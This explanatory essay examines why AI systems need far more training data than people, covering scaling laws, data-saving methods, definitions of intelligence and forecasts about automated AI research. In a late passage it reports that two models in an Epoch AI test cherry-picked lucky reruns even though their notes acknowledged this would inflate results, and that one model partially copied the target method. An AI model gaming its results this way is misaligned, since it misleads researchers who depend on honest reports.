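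This is the strongest reply because it takes into account that people have had more than driving lessons and still points to a gap. But the evidence for it is that nobody has built such a system, which could have other explanations. The model might be too large for a car's computer, for instance, or too expensive to train. Companies that began work on self-driving cars years ago also had to use the methods available then.

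In-context learning can't yet settle the question, because 30 hours of driving doesn't fit in a model's input. If sights and sounds add up to 100 billion tokens by adulthood, the middle of Patel's range, a person takes in about 260 tokens per waking second, or 28 million in 30 hours. DeepSeek's model accepts one million tokens. The model would have to compress the lessons into notes, which is hard for a skill like steering around a cyclist, or store them in its parameters.

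The test also equalises only experience before the task. A baby starts those 18 years with what evolution has provided, possibly including the rewards that Marblestone describes, while the algorithm starts with what its designers gave it. If the machine failed, we still wouldn't know whether it needed a better learning algorithm or a better starting point.

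## Whether larger models and better use of data would close the gap

AI systems may also need so much data because their developers have had little reason to use less. Web text costs almost nothing to copy, and a program that plays Go against itself can produce as many games as its computing power allows. Gu writes in *More learning, less data* that researchers have long known that models need far more data than people, but ignored this because training on more data worked so well. If so, the ratio partly reflects a choice, and developers could lower it by building larger models or by getting more out of each example.

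Developers have a growing incentive to use less data. Kim and colleagues note that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. Expert demonstrations were never cheap, and Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the companies producing them earn billions of dollars a year. Recent experiments give some idea of how much less data developers could use.

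### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to each model's loss, or average prediction error:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With a = 0.34, for example, using ten times as many parameters divides A/N^a by about 2.2.

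Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. The compute-optimal choice, which gives the lowest loss for the budget, is about 20 tokens per parameter. In a test of this ratio, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat a model four times its size that had used the same amount of computing. Researchers now call this ratio the Chinchilla law.

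### How much data an infinitely large model would save

A larger model can reach the same loss with less data, because its smaller size term leaves room for a larger data term. To find the limit of this saving, start with a compute-optimal model. Making it 1% larger and training it on 1% less data would leave its loss almost unchanged, since otherwise there would be a better choice for the same budget. This requires:

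a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no size term. If it reaches the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′, its data term must equal that whole sum:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D ÷ D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the original exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the data needed falls by a factor of 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published formula less accurate. Its corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. Both results support Patel's claim that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten.

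The table applies the corrected law to Chinchilla. Each row has the same loss.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Data saving | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 700 billion | 390 billion | 3.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 7 trillion | 250 billion | 5.5 times | 18 times |
| 100 trillion | 210 billion | 6.6 times | 220 times |
| Infinite | 190 billion | 7.4 times | Infinite |

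The last saving is slightly above 7.1 because Chinchilla isn't quite compute-optimal under the corrected law. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in size, and the rest is very expensive. A developer who could get more text for free would have had no reason to pay for 220 times as much computing to use less of it.

The limit of ten is approximate. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla law makes its largest errors when a model is very large or very small for its amount of data. They therefore raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power, which they estimate from training runs. The derivation above does not depend on this power, so the same formula applies with their exponents. It gives a saving of 7.7 for one set of runs and 2.7 for another, compared with about 14 and 8 when the original law is fitted to the same runs. All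 four figures are far below a factor of thousands.

### Small models that need more data

The derivation applies only to compute-optimal models, but developers often train models on much more data than is compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this to get a small model that is cheap to run. Most of such a model's avoidable loss comes from its small size, so a larger model could match it with far less data.

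The maximum saving for DeepSeek's model depends on which parameters are counted. Counting all 1.6 trillion, the model had about 21 tokens per parameter, and the corrected law gives a maximum saving of a factor of 8, which would reduce the gap to a 13-year-old from 5.5 orders of magnitude to 4.6. Counting only the 49 billion that are active for any one token, it had about 670 tokens per parameter, and the maximum saving is a factor of 77, which would reduce the gap to 3.6. It is unclear which count is more appropriate, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to models that use all their parameters for every token. Both estimates also extrapolate well beyond their experiments, since DeepSeek used 66 times as many tokens as the largest amount they tested.

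Self-driving cars face a stricter limit on model size, because the network has to run on a computer in the car. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. If driving follows something like the Chinchilla law, a network of that size can't get its loss below E + A/N^a, however much data it trains on. Reaching a loss just above that floor would take an enormous amount of data, while a larger network might need much less. The essay doesn't show that driving follows such a law, but its argument is a good reason not to attribute all of a driving system's data use to its learning method.

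### The brain as a very large model

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Patel estimates that the largest current models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger cuts the data it needs by a factor of about 4. Patel concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

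*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* offers another explanation, which is that the brain may combine an enormous number of parameters with very little data. A short life limits how much an animal can experience, but evolution could give its brain more connections, although these would require more food. If we count 200 million words by age 18, the brain gets two tokens per million synapses, whereas Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter. If we count 100 billion tokens of sights and sounds, the brain gets one token per thousand synapses, which is still 20,000 times lower than Chinchilla's ratio.

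We can't use the Chinchilla law to determine how a network like this would learn. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the law from models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The brain has over 6,000 times as many synapses as their largest model had parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates to larger training runs. Patel's calculation is therefore good evidence about moderately enlarging current models, but it can't rule out that a network learns differently when it is far larger than the amount of data seems to warrant.

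The closest experiments give little sign of this, however. Besiroglu and colleagues found five runs in the original data with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar amounts of computing, for reasons that remain unclear. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, close to the number of words a person meets by 18. With ordinary settings, models that were too large began to overfit, meaning that they fitted their training text better while getting worse at predicting new text. With better settings, the loss kept falling as the models grew, and followed this curve:

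loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02 (with N in billions of parameters)

The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 0.14 tokens per parameter. According to the curve, making it infinitely large would lower its loss by only another 0.04. The brain has about 70,000 times fewer words per synapse than this model had tokens per parameter. The curve could still change before models reach the brain's ratio, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it will.

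Models might need a different training method to benefit from such a size. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes training multi-trillion-parameter models on small, varied, carefully filtered datasets, with unusually large parameter updates. The models would perform poorly for most of their training and then arrive at a solution that generalises much better. Gwern thinks brains may learn this way, but rates the idea as unlikely to be right.

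Byrnes accepts that size could in principle explain the brain's data efficiency, but thinks it probably doesn't, because brains learn continually, plan with a model of the world, and have cortical circuits that look nothing like the layers of a language model. Researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate one neuron from the cortex, however, which suggests that counting synapses as parameters understates the brain's size. Byrnes replies that much of what a neuron does may be irrelevant to its function. For instance, engineers need 22 parameters to describe the physics of a transistor that only serves as an on/off switch.

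The Chinchilla law also compares models at equal loss, which is a poor measure of human skill. Language models from 2022 already predicted the next token better than people do. If a person can reason well while predicting text badly, a model might need less data to match the person's reasoning than to reach Chinchilla's loss, but we can't use the law to work out how much less.

### Repeating the same text

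The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text. Training on a text four times therefore reduces the amount of unique text needed by up to a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. It takes four times as much computing as one pass, but no more than a single pass over the larger text. Further passes help less and less.

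Kim and colleagues tried to find out how far developers could go if computing were free. Their baseline already repeated the 200 million tokens and used the best model size. They made two changes:

- They increased weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training and makes overfitting less likely. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one.
- They trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

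They estimate that the baseline would need 2.29 times as much text to match the first change and 5.17 times as much to match both. These figures assume infinitely large models, and the second also assumes infinitely many of them. The best ensemble they actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and the baseline would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. If each model made 16 passes, as the team's rule for ensembles implies, training the ensemble took about 11,000 times as much computing as training a compute-optimal model on the same text would. The finished system can be smaller, though. A single model with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight after training partly on text the ensemble had written.

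The team reports a larger data saving for a model that was already pretrained. Eight copies of a Llama model, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The team puts the improvement in data efficiency at 17.5-fold, but some of it came from better settings. Smaller training batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, while the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings.

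It is uncertain whether savings like these would hold for the largest models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) improves the method further, but tests only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 billion unique tokens. It also finds that the best results can require so many sequential training steps that training would take too long for developers with a deadline.

### Writing new documents from old ones

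A model can also learn from variations on its training text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a search program finds pairs of related documents in the training data, such as a review of a novel and an article about its author. A language model then learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first. It uses this training to write new documents based on the existing ones, and the researchers train another model on a mixture of both. No stronger model supplies the text, although the search uses an outside model to judge which documents are similar.

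The researchers tested this on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Their models beat ones trained on repeats of the original documents for the same number of tokens. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, their improvement in question answering was up to about 60% of the improvement from having 20 times as much unique text. If every doubling of the data improves the answers by the same amount, this equals the improvement from having at most 6 times as much text, or 0.8 orders of magnitude.

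The final training runs used no more computing than the runs they were compared with, but searching, training the writing model and generating the text required extra computing. The method therefore makes most sense when good text is harder to get than computing power.

### Practising on patterns without words

Some researchers have tried to give models useful priors before they see any language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells all change step by step according to the same rule. Each grid had 12 by 12 cells with ten possible values, and the rule was a small random neural network that determined each cell's next value from the cells around it. The researchers discarded patterns that were too easy to compress. To predict the rest, a model had to work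 out the rule from earlier grids and apply it to the next one.

After 164 million tokens of this, the models went through ordinary pretraining on text. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss, was up to 6% lower than that of models trained on text alone. They also matched those models with up to 1.6 times fewer tokens in total, a saving of 0.2 orders of magnitude. The extra training added only about 4% to even the shortest text run, which had 4 billion tokens, so the method appeared to save both data and computing, which few methods do.

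Stern and colleagues later cast doubt on this result. They repeated one of the experiments and found a similar improvement of 5.4%. But when they changed the size of the random numbers that represent each token before training begins, the model trained only on text improved by 9.0%, and the advantage of training on automata disappeared. In another experiment, they gave both kinds of training the same total amount of computing. When only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating the text worked better than using some of the computing to train on automata.

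Training on the automata still helped when its compute was added to that of the text training and the text was limited to 50 or 100 million tokens. By a billion tokens, the benefit was gone. A child hears roughly 50 to 100 million words, so experience without words may be useful to a learner that gets very little language, even if it makes no difference to a model with trillions of tokens.

### Keeping what an agent learned

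These methods all deal with pretraining. Models learn a single new task quickly from material in their input, but they lose what they learned when that material is removed. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, tried to store this learning in the model's parameters without further practice on the task.

In this method, a model attempts a task several times, with its earlier attempts in its input. A copy of the model that can see a processed record of the attempts then goes back through them and writes down what it would now do at each point, much as a chess player might go over a lost game to look for better moves. A second copy learns to make the same decisions without seeing the record.

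The researchers tested the method on 749 programming tasks and six text adventure games. The programming scores are percentages of tasks solved, and the game scores are averages on a common scale.

| What the model had | Programming | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of the tasks | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| Record of earlier attempts in its input | 76.4 | 45.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the record | 8.0 | 17.8 |
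| The new method, with no record in its input | 51.4 | 43.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 17.7 | 29.9 |

Reinforcement learning used 9.6 times as many attempts as the new method on the programming tasks and 57.2 times as many on the games (1.0 and 1.8 orders of magnitude). It still scored lower, so the gap in attempts at equal skill would be larger. The new method's extra computing went mainly into writing improved decisions, which for the programming tasks came to 2.8 times as much text as the original record of 61.7 million tokens. When they came to only 0.17 times as much text as the record, the model kept less than a third of what it had gained from the record, compared with about two thirds in the full version.

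This is a promising answer to Patel's complaint that new skills take too much data, but most of the improvement was on tasks the model had already attempted. The model's success rate on 494 new programming tasks rose from 4.6% to 8.8%. A person who had worked through hundreds of programming problems would probably improve more on new ones, although the study didn't include people.

### How far the savings could go together

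For DeepSeek's model, the most favourable estimates are a factor of 77 from size, 4 from repetition and 6 from synthetic documents. Multiplying them gives a factor of about 1,800, which would reduce the ratio between the model's training data and a 13-year-old's words from 330,000 to about 180 (2.3 orders of magnitude).

This is almost certainly too optimistic. Nobody can build an infinitely large model, and repetition and synthetic documents partly extract the same information from a text. Byrnes also objects that methods like repetition help developers who are short of data but are somewhat beside the point in a comparison with people, because time a person spends replaying a memory or imagining a game is time not spent on new experience. If each of the four passes counts as experience, that factor of 4 disappears from the comparison.

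Developers' choices could therefore explain a substantial part of the training gap, but probably not all of it. The remaining factor of 180 or more doesn't have to come entirely from a worse learning method, since DeepSeek's model also learned many things that no 13-year-old knows.

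## What a large gap says about machine intelligence

Some people draw sweeping conclusions from the part of the training gap that would probably remain even with bigger models and better use of data. They reason that if intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet argues, and AI systems learn very inefficiently, then these systems can't be very intelligent, however many tasks they do well. Yarrow Bouchard, the source of the 2,500-fold figure for StarCraft, also concludes that human-level AI is a long way off.

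One can dispute the definition of intelligence, the claim that AI learns inefficiently, or the step from inefficiency to a forecast.

### Rewarding success instead of efficient learning

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs, flies and robots alike. IQ is unsuitable because it compares a person with a larger group of people, and there is no obvious group to compare a machine with. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

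universal intelligence = sum over all environments of [ 2^(−K) × V ]

V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has 32 times the weight of one that takes 15.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, learning speed matters only because faster learners collect more reward. In a game of 1,000 rounds that gives a reward of 0.001 for each correct move, a player that works out the right move after 10 rounds scores 0.99, and one that needs 500 rounds scores 0.50. A third player has already practiced for a million rounds, so it knows the move from the start and scores 1.00. Legg and Hutter's formula ranks this player first. Chollet's would give it little or no credit, because it learned the solution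 before the game began.

A training gap therefore doesn't affect a system's universal intelligence, but an adaptation gap lowers it. Preparing an agent for a single game hardly raises its score, because the score is a sum over every environment a computer could simulate. The score does rise if the agent is prepared for a very wide range of tasks, which is roughly what AI companies do when they train models on trillions of tokens. Chollet objects that the skill gained this way comes from the data, but under Legg and Hutter's definition, that doesn't matter.

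Their formula gives simple environments more weight, which they justify by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The situations we most want machines to handle may not be simple. The formula is also uncomputable, for the same reason as Chollet's, so nobody can use it to prove that a model scores higher than a person.

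Chollet traces the disagreement to the founders of the field. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. A rival definition, which paraphrases John McCarthy, is making machines do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. A model that learns to draft good merger reports from ten thousand expert examples is a success by Minsky's definition but not by McCarthy's.

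### More than one kind of intelligence

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, doubts that intelligence is a single quantity. She distinguishes between the curiosity that leads children to explore the world, the skill adults use to pursue goals they already have, and the ability to care for others. These abilities can conflict, as when a child who tries everything learns a lot but gets little done.

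The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) presents three of Gopnik's stories about intelligence, including one based on the folk tale of stone soup. In the folk tale, travellers offer to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. Gopnik has compared language models to this soup, because people wrote the text that the models learn from and rated the models' answers. If Gopnik is right, a large gap is evidence that a model is weak at exploring and learning, but it doesn't show how good the model is at anything else.

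People still have good reason to talk about intelligence as one thing, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Legg and Hutter point out that the standard tests all measure approximately the same thing and predict academic performance. But this pattern was found in people and need not hold for machines. Chollet notes that scores on tests of physical fitness would correlate too, since someone who runs well can usually also swim and climb. A forklift can lift more than any athlete but can't do a sit-up. Similarly, fast learning and high skill go together in people, but a machine can be highly skilled without learning fast, as Deep Blue was.

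### Inefficient at what?

AI systems use a lot of data in training, but on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed only about half as many actions as a typical successful human player. This result exposes a weakness in the argument that a large data gap counts against machine intelligence. The argument defines intelligence as the ability to cope with new tasks, but its most striking numbers are training totals.

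If Astra needed a lot of training data to become a quick learner, that is a fair criticism of the training method but a less convincing one of the trained model. We would normally say that two graduates who pick up a new job equally fast learn equally well, even if one spent twice as long at school.

But models don't learn quickly from every kind of experience. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggled to learn from playing it. Stronger models have come out since, but this is still a reason not to assume that Astra's results in short puzzle games carry over to longer, messier ones.

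### What the 2026 proofs refute

Bouchard wrote in late 2025 that language models had been trained on nearly everything people have written and had answered billions of prompts, yet had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific or technical field. Bouchard attributed this to models generalising very weakly beyond their data, and doubted that even a million times more training would fix it.

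About half a year later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős thought that as one adds points to a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

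In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The question concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant stays easy to compute as the table grows, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), reports that both proofs come with versions for the proof-checking program Lean. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026).

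These results show that a learner can make discoveries without being data-efficient. The models could not have copied the proofs from their training data, because nobody had found them yet.

However, the results are compatible with a very large training gap. An unusually diligent mathematician who read 5,000 papers of 10,000 words each would add only 50 million words to the 200 million that a person encounters by age 18. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek's, would still have seen about 130,000 times as much text, or 5.1 orders of magnitude more.

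Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a learner that needs a lot of data. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can have a model practise on huge numbers of problems without paying an expert to mark each attempt. The model can also try many approaches to an open problem and keep the one that works, whereas a therapist can't try a thousand replies on one patient. Bouchard cites psychotherapy as a field with hardly any data, since privacy concerns make it hard for professors even to show students a recording of a real session. The proofs don't refute this part of Bouchard's argument, which is about fields where practice and checking are difficult.

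The two results of 2026 make it harder to use Chollet's definition to dismiss what models achieve. For Chollet, intelligence lies in the process that produces a solution, and in both cases that process included a model's own search for a proof. By this standard, the model deserves at least some of the credit. How much it deserves under Chollet's formula depends on how much relevant mathematics it had already learned, which nobody can measure.

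### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

Bouchard put the chance of human-level AI before the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. Bouchard argues that AI companies compensate for inefficient learning with more data and computing, and that they will run out of both. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. For many jobs the data doesn't exist, and in others the work changes too fast for a slow learner to keep up.

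This is a good argument that scaling alone won't produce human-level AI. But a probability of one in a thousand also requires assuming that nobody will find a much more efficient method in the meantime. Bouchard accepts that data efficiency has improved over the past decade, but expects the improvement to remain too slow.

Byrnes agrees that current methods lack something fundamental but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a fairly simple, undiscovered "core of intelligence". His evidence is the human brain. Its cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, yet people learned to farm, do science and build rockets without any change to its design. Byrnes therefore expects that a future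 AI won't need separate research and training for each new job, just as people can learn to operate a new kind of robot without being bred for it.

He guesses that human-level AI will need only about as much computing as one gaming graphics card provides, even for training. That is a thousandth of what companies used to train language models in 2022. He expects human-level AI in "probably 5–25 years". Once the new method produces anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence could take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of work.

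The brain is good evidence that better learning algorithms are possible, though we don't know how much of its efficiency is innate. It is much weaker evidence that a graphics card could run them, a guess that Byrnes says rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. Most known ways to save data also use more computing, as Kim and colleagues' ensembles did.

Byrnes anticipates the objection that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have found it. He replies that the Riemann hypothesis also remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and that it might turn out to have an elegant proof. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. This supports his point that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and then be solved. But AI's role in the proof is some evidence against his prediction that language models will be no more important in finding the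 new algorithm than earlier research tools, such as programming libraries and search engines.

Bouchard and Byrnes disagree mainly about how soon someone will have the right idea. The size of the gap doesn't help settle this, because closing a gap of five orders of magnitude could take fifty small improvements or one large one.

### When inefficient training pays

For many purposes, companies may not need to close the gap at all. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who could become a competent programmer only by reading every public repository on GitHub. Nobody would train such a person, who would be old before finishing and could then work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model on all that code at once and use what it learned in billions of sessions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often people need the skill:

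break-even number of uses = cost of teaching the skill ÷ saving per use

In a hypothetical example, a person does a task for $11 and a model does it for $1, so each use of the model saves $10. Training the model costs $50 million in expert examples and computing. Training a model that needed a hundredth of the data would cost $500,000.

| Task | Times done | Total saving | Worth $50 million? | Worth $500,000? |
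|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contract | 100 million | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist tax filing | 1 million | $10 million | No | Yes |
| One factory's unusual paperwork | 1,000 | $10,000 | No | No |

The inefficient model is good enough to handle the contracts, and the more efficient one could also handle the tax filings. Automating the factory's paperwork is worthwhile only if teaching it to the model costs almost nothing, for instance because the model can learn it from a manual in its input.

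Data efficiency therefore affects which work AI takes over. Patel expects AI to take over common tasks first and thinks jobs full of unusual problems, including software engineering, will take longer. He would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. This result is consistent with Patel's view, but models can fail at such tasks for many reasons, so it doesn't show that slow learning was the cause.

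Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, goes further than Patel and thinks the comparison with people misdirects researchers. On this view, a model with a very long input and good access to a company's documents may do a job well without learning it the way a new employee would. Engineers would likewise have made slower progress on aeroplanes if they had insisted on flapping wings. This is a sensible warning against copying people for its own sake, but it has less force for jobs where the useful knowledge isn't in any document, because there the model has to learn from a small amount of experience, whatever method it uses.

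### Could AI find a better way to learn?

AI companies hope to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends this plan. It accepts that the first AI systems to match human researchers will probably still need far more data than people do to learn a new skill. They would make up for this with speed, numbers and knowledge. Working mostly inside a data centre, they would then look for a learning algorithm at least as efficient as the brain's.

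Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks could also work in the physical world, and that doubts about this confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. Similarly, the human brain evolved for life on the savannah, but people now use it for string theory. With an efficient algorithm, collecting data for each job would also be quick, since 1,000 people recording their work for four months would give the AI over 300 years of experience.

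Inefficient learning would still hinder the search. Today's models understand current methods because they were trained on millions of tutorials, blog posts and code files. If AI systems invented a fundamentally new method, no such material would exist, and they might be slow to learn it. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". It expects this and other data problems to slow progress by less than a factor of two, because AI could write its own practice material. That estimate is a judgement, and Forethought also says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language model training has improved so far.

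Epoch AI has tested a small version of the plan. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the human method, which is a way of learning from fewer attempts.

In standard reinforcement learning, a model might write eight programs for the same problem, two of which pass the tests. Every token in a failed program then gets the same small penalty, although most of the program may be fine. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, instead put the error message into the input of a copy of the model. The copy rereads the failed program and gives a new probability for each token:

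signal for a token = log( probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it )

If the error message lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to write that token again. Tokens unrelated to the error get a signal near zero. On a set of programming problems, the method matched the final accuracy of standard training with a quarter as many attempts, a saving of 0.6 orders of magnitude. It eventually solved 48.8% of the problems, compared with 41.2% for standard training.

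Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and it seems to have come from older methods Sol had already learned. Fable's method didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, despite acknowledging in their notes that this would inflate the results. Newer models whose training data probably described the human method still couldn't fully match it, though GPT-6 Astra came closest by partially copying it.

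In mathematics, Lean rejects a faulty proof at once, however confident the model is. But a researcher testing a training method has to run slow, expensive experiments whose results vary by chance, and has to resist picking the lucky ones. Success at proving theorems is therefore limited evidence that models can invent better ways to learn. In another study, Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that it is unclear whether this weakness will slow progress.

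Forethought's argument is about future systems that match human researchers, so a failure by mid-2026 models doesn't refute it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could already handle the incremental work between major shifts in method.

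But incremental work might take a long time to close a gap this large. The AI company Prime Intellect has agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method needs 3,290 steps, and the latest record claim on the public leaderboard is 2,600. If every step uses the same amount of text, the record method needs about 21% less. Closing a gap of 5.5 orders of magnitude would take about 54 successive improvements of that size, or about nine fourfold improvements like Hübotter and colleagues'.
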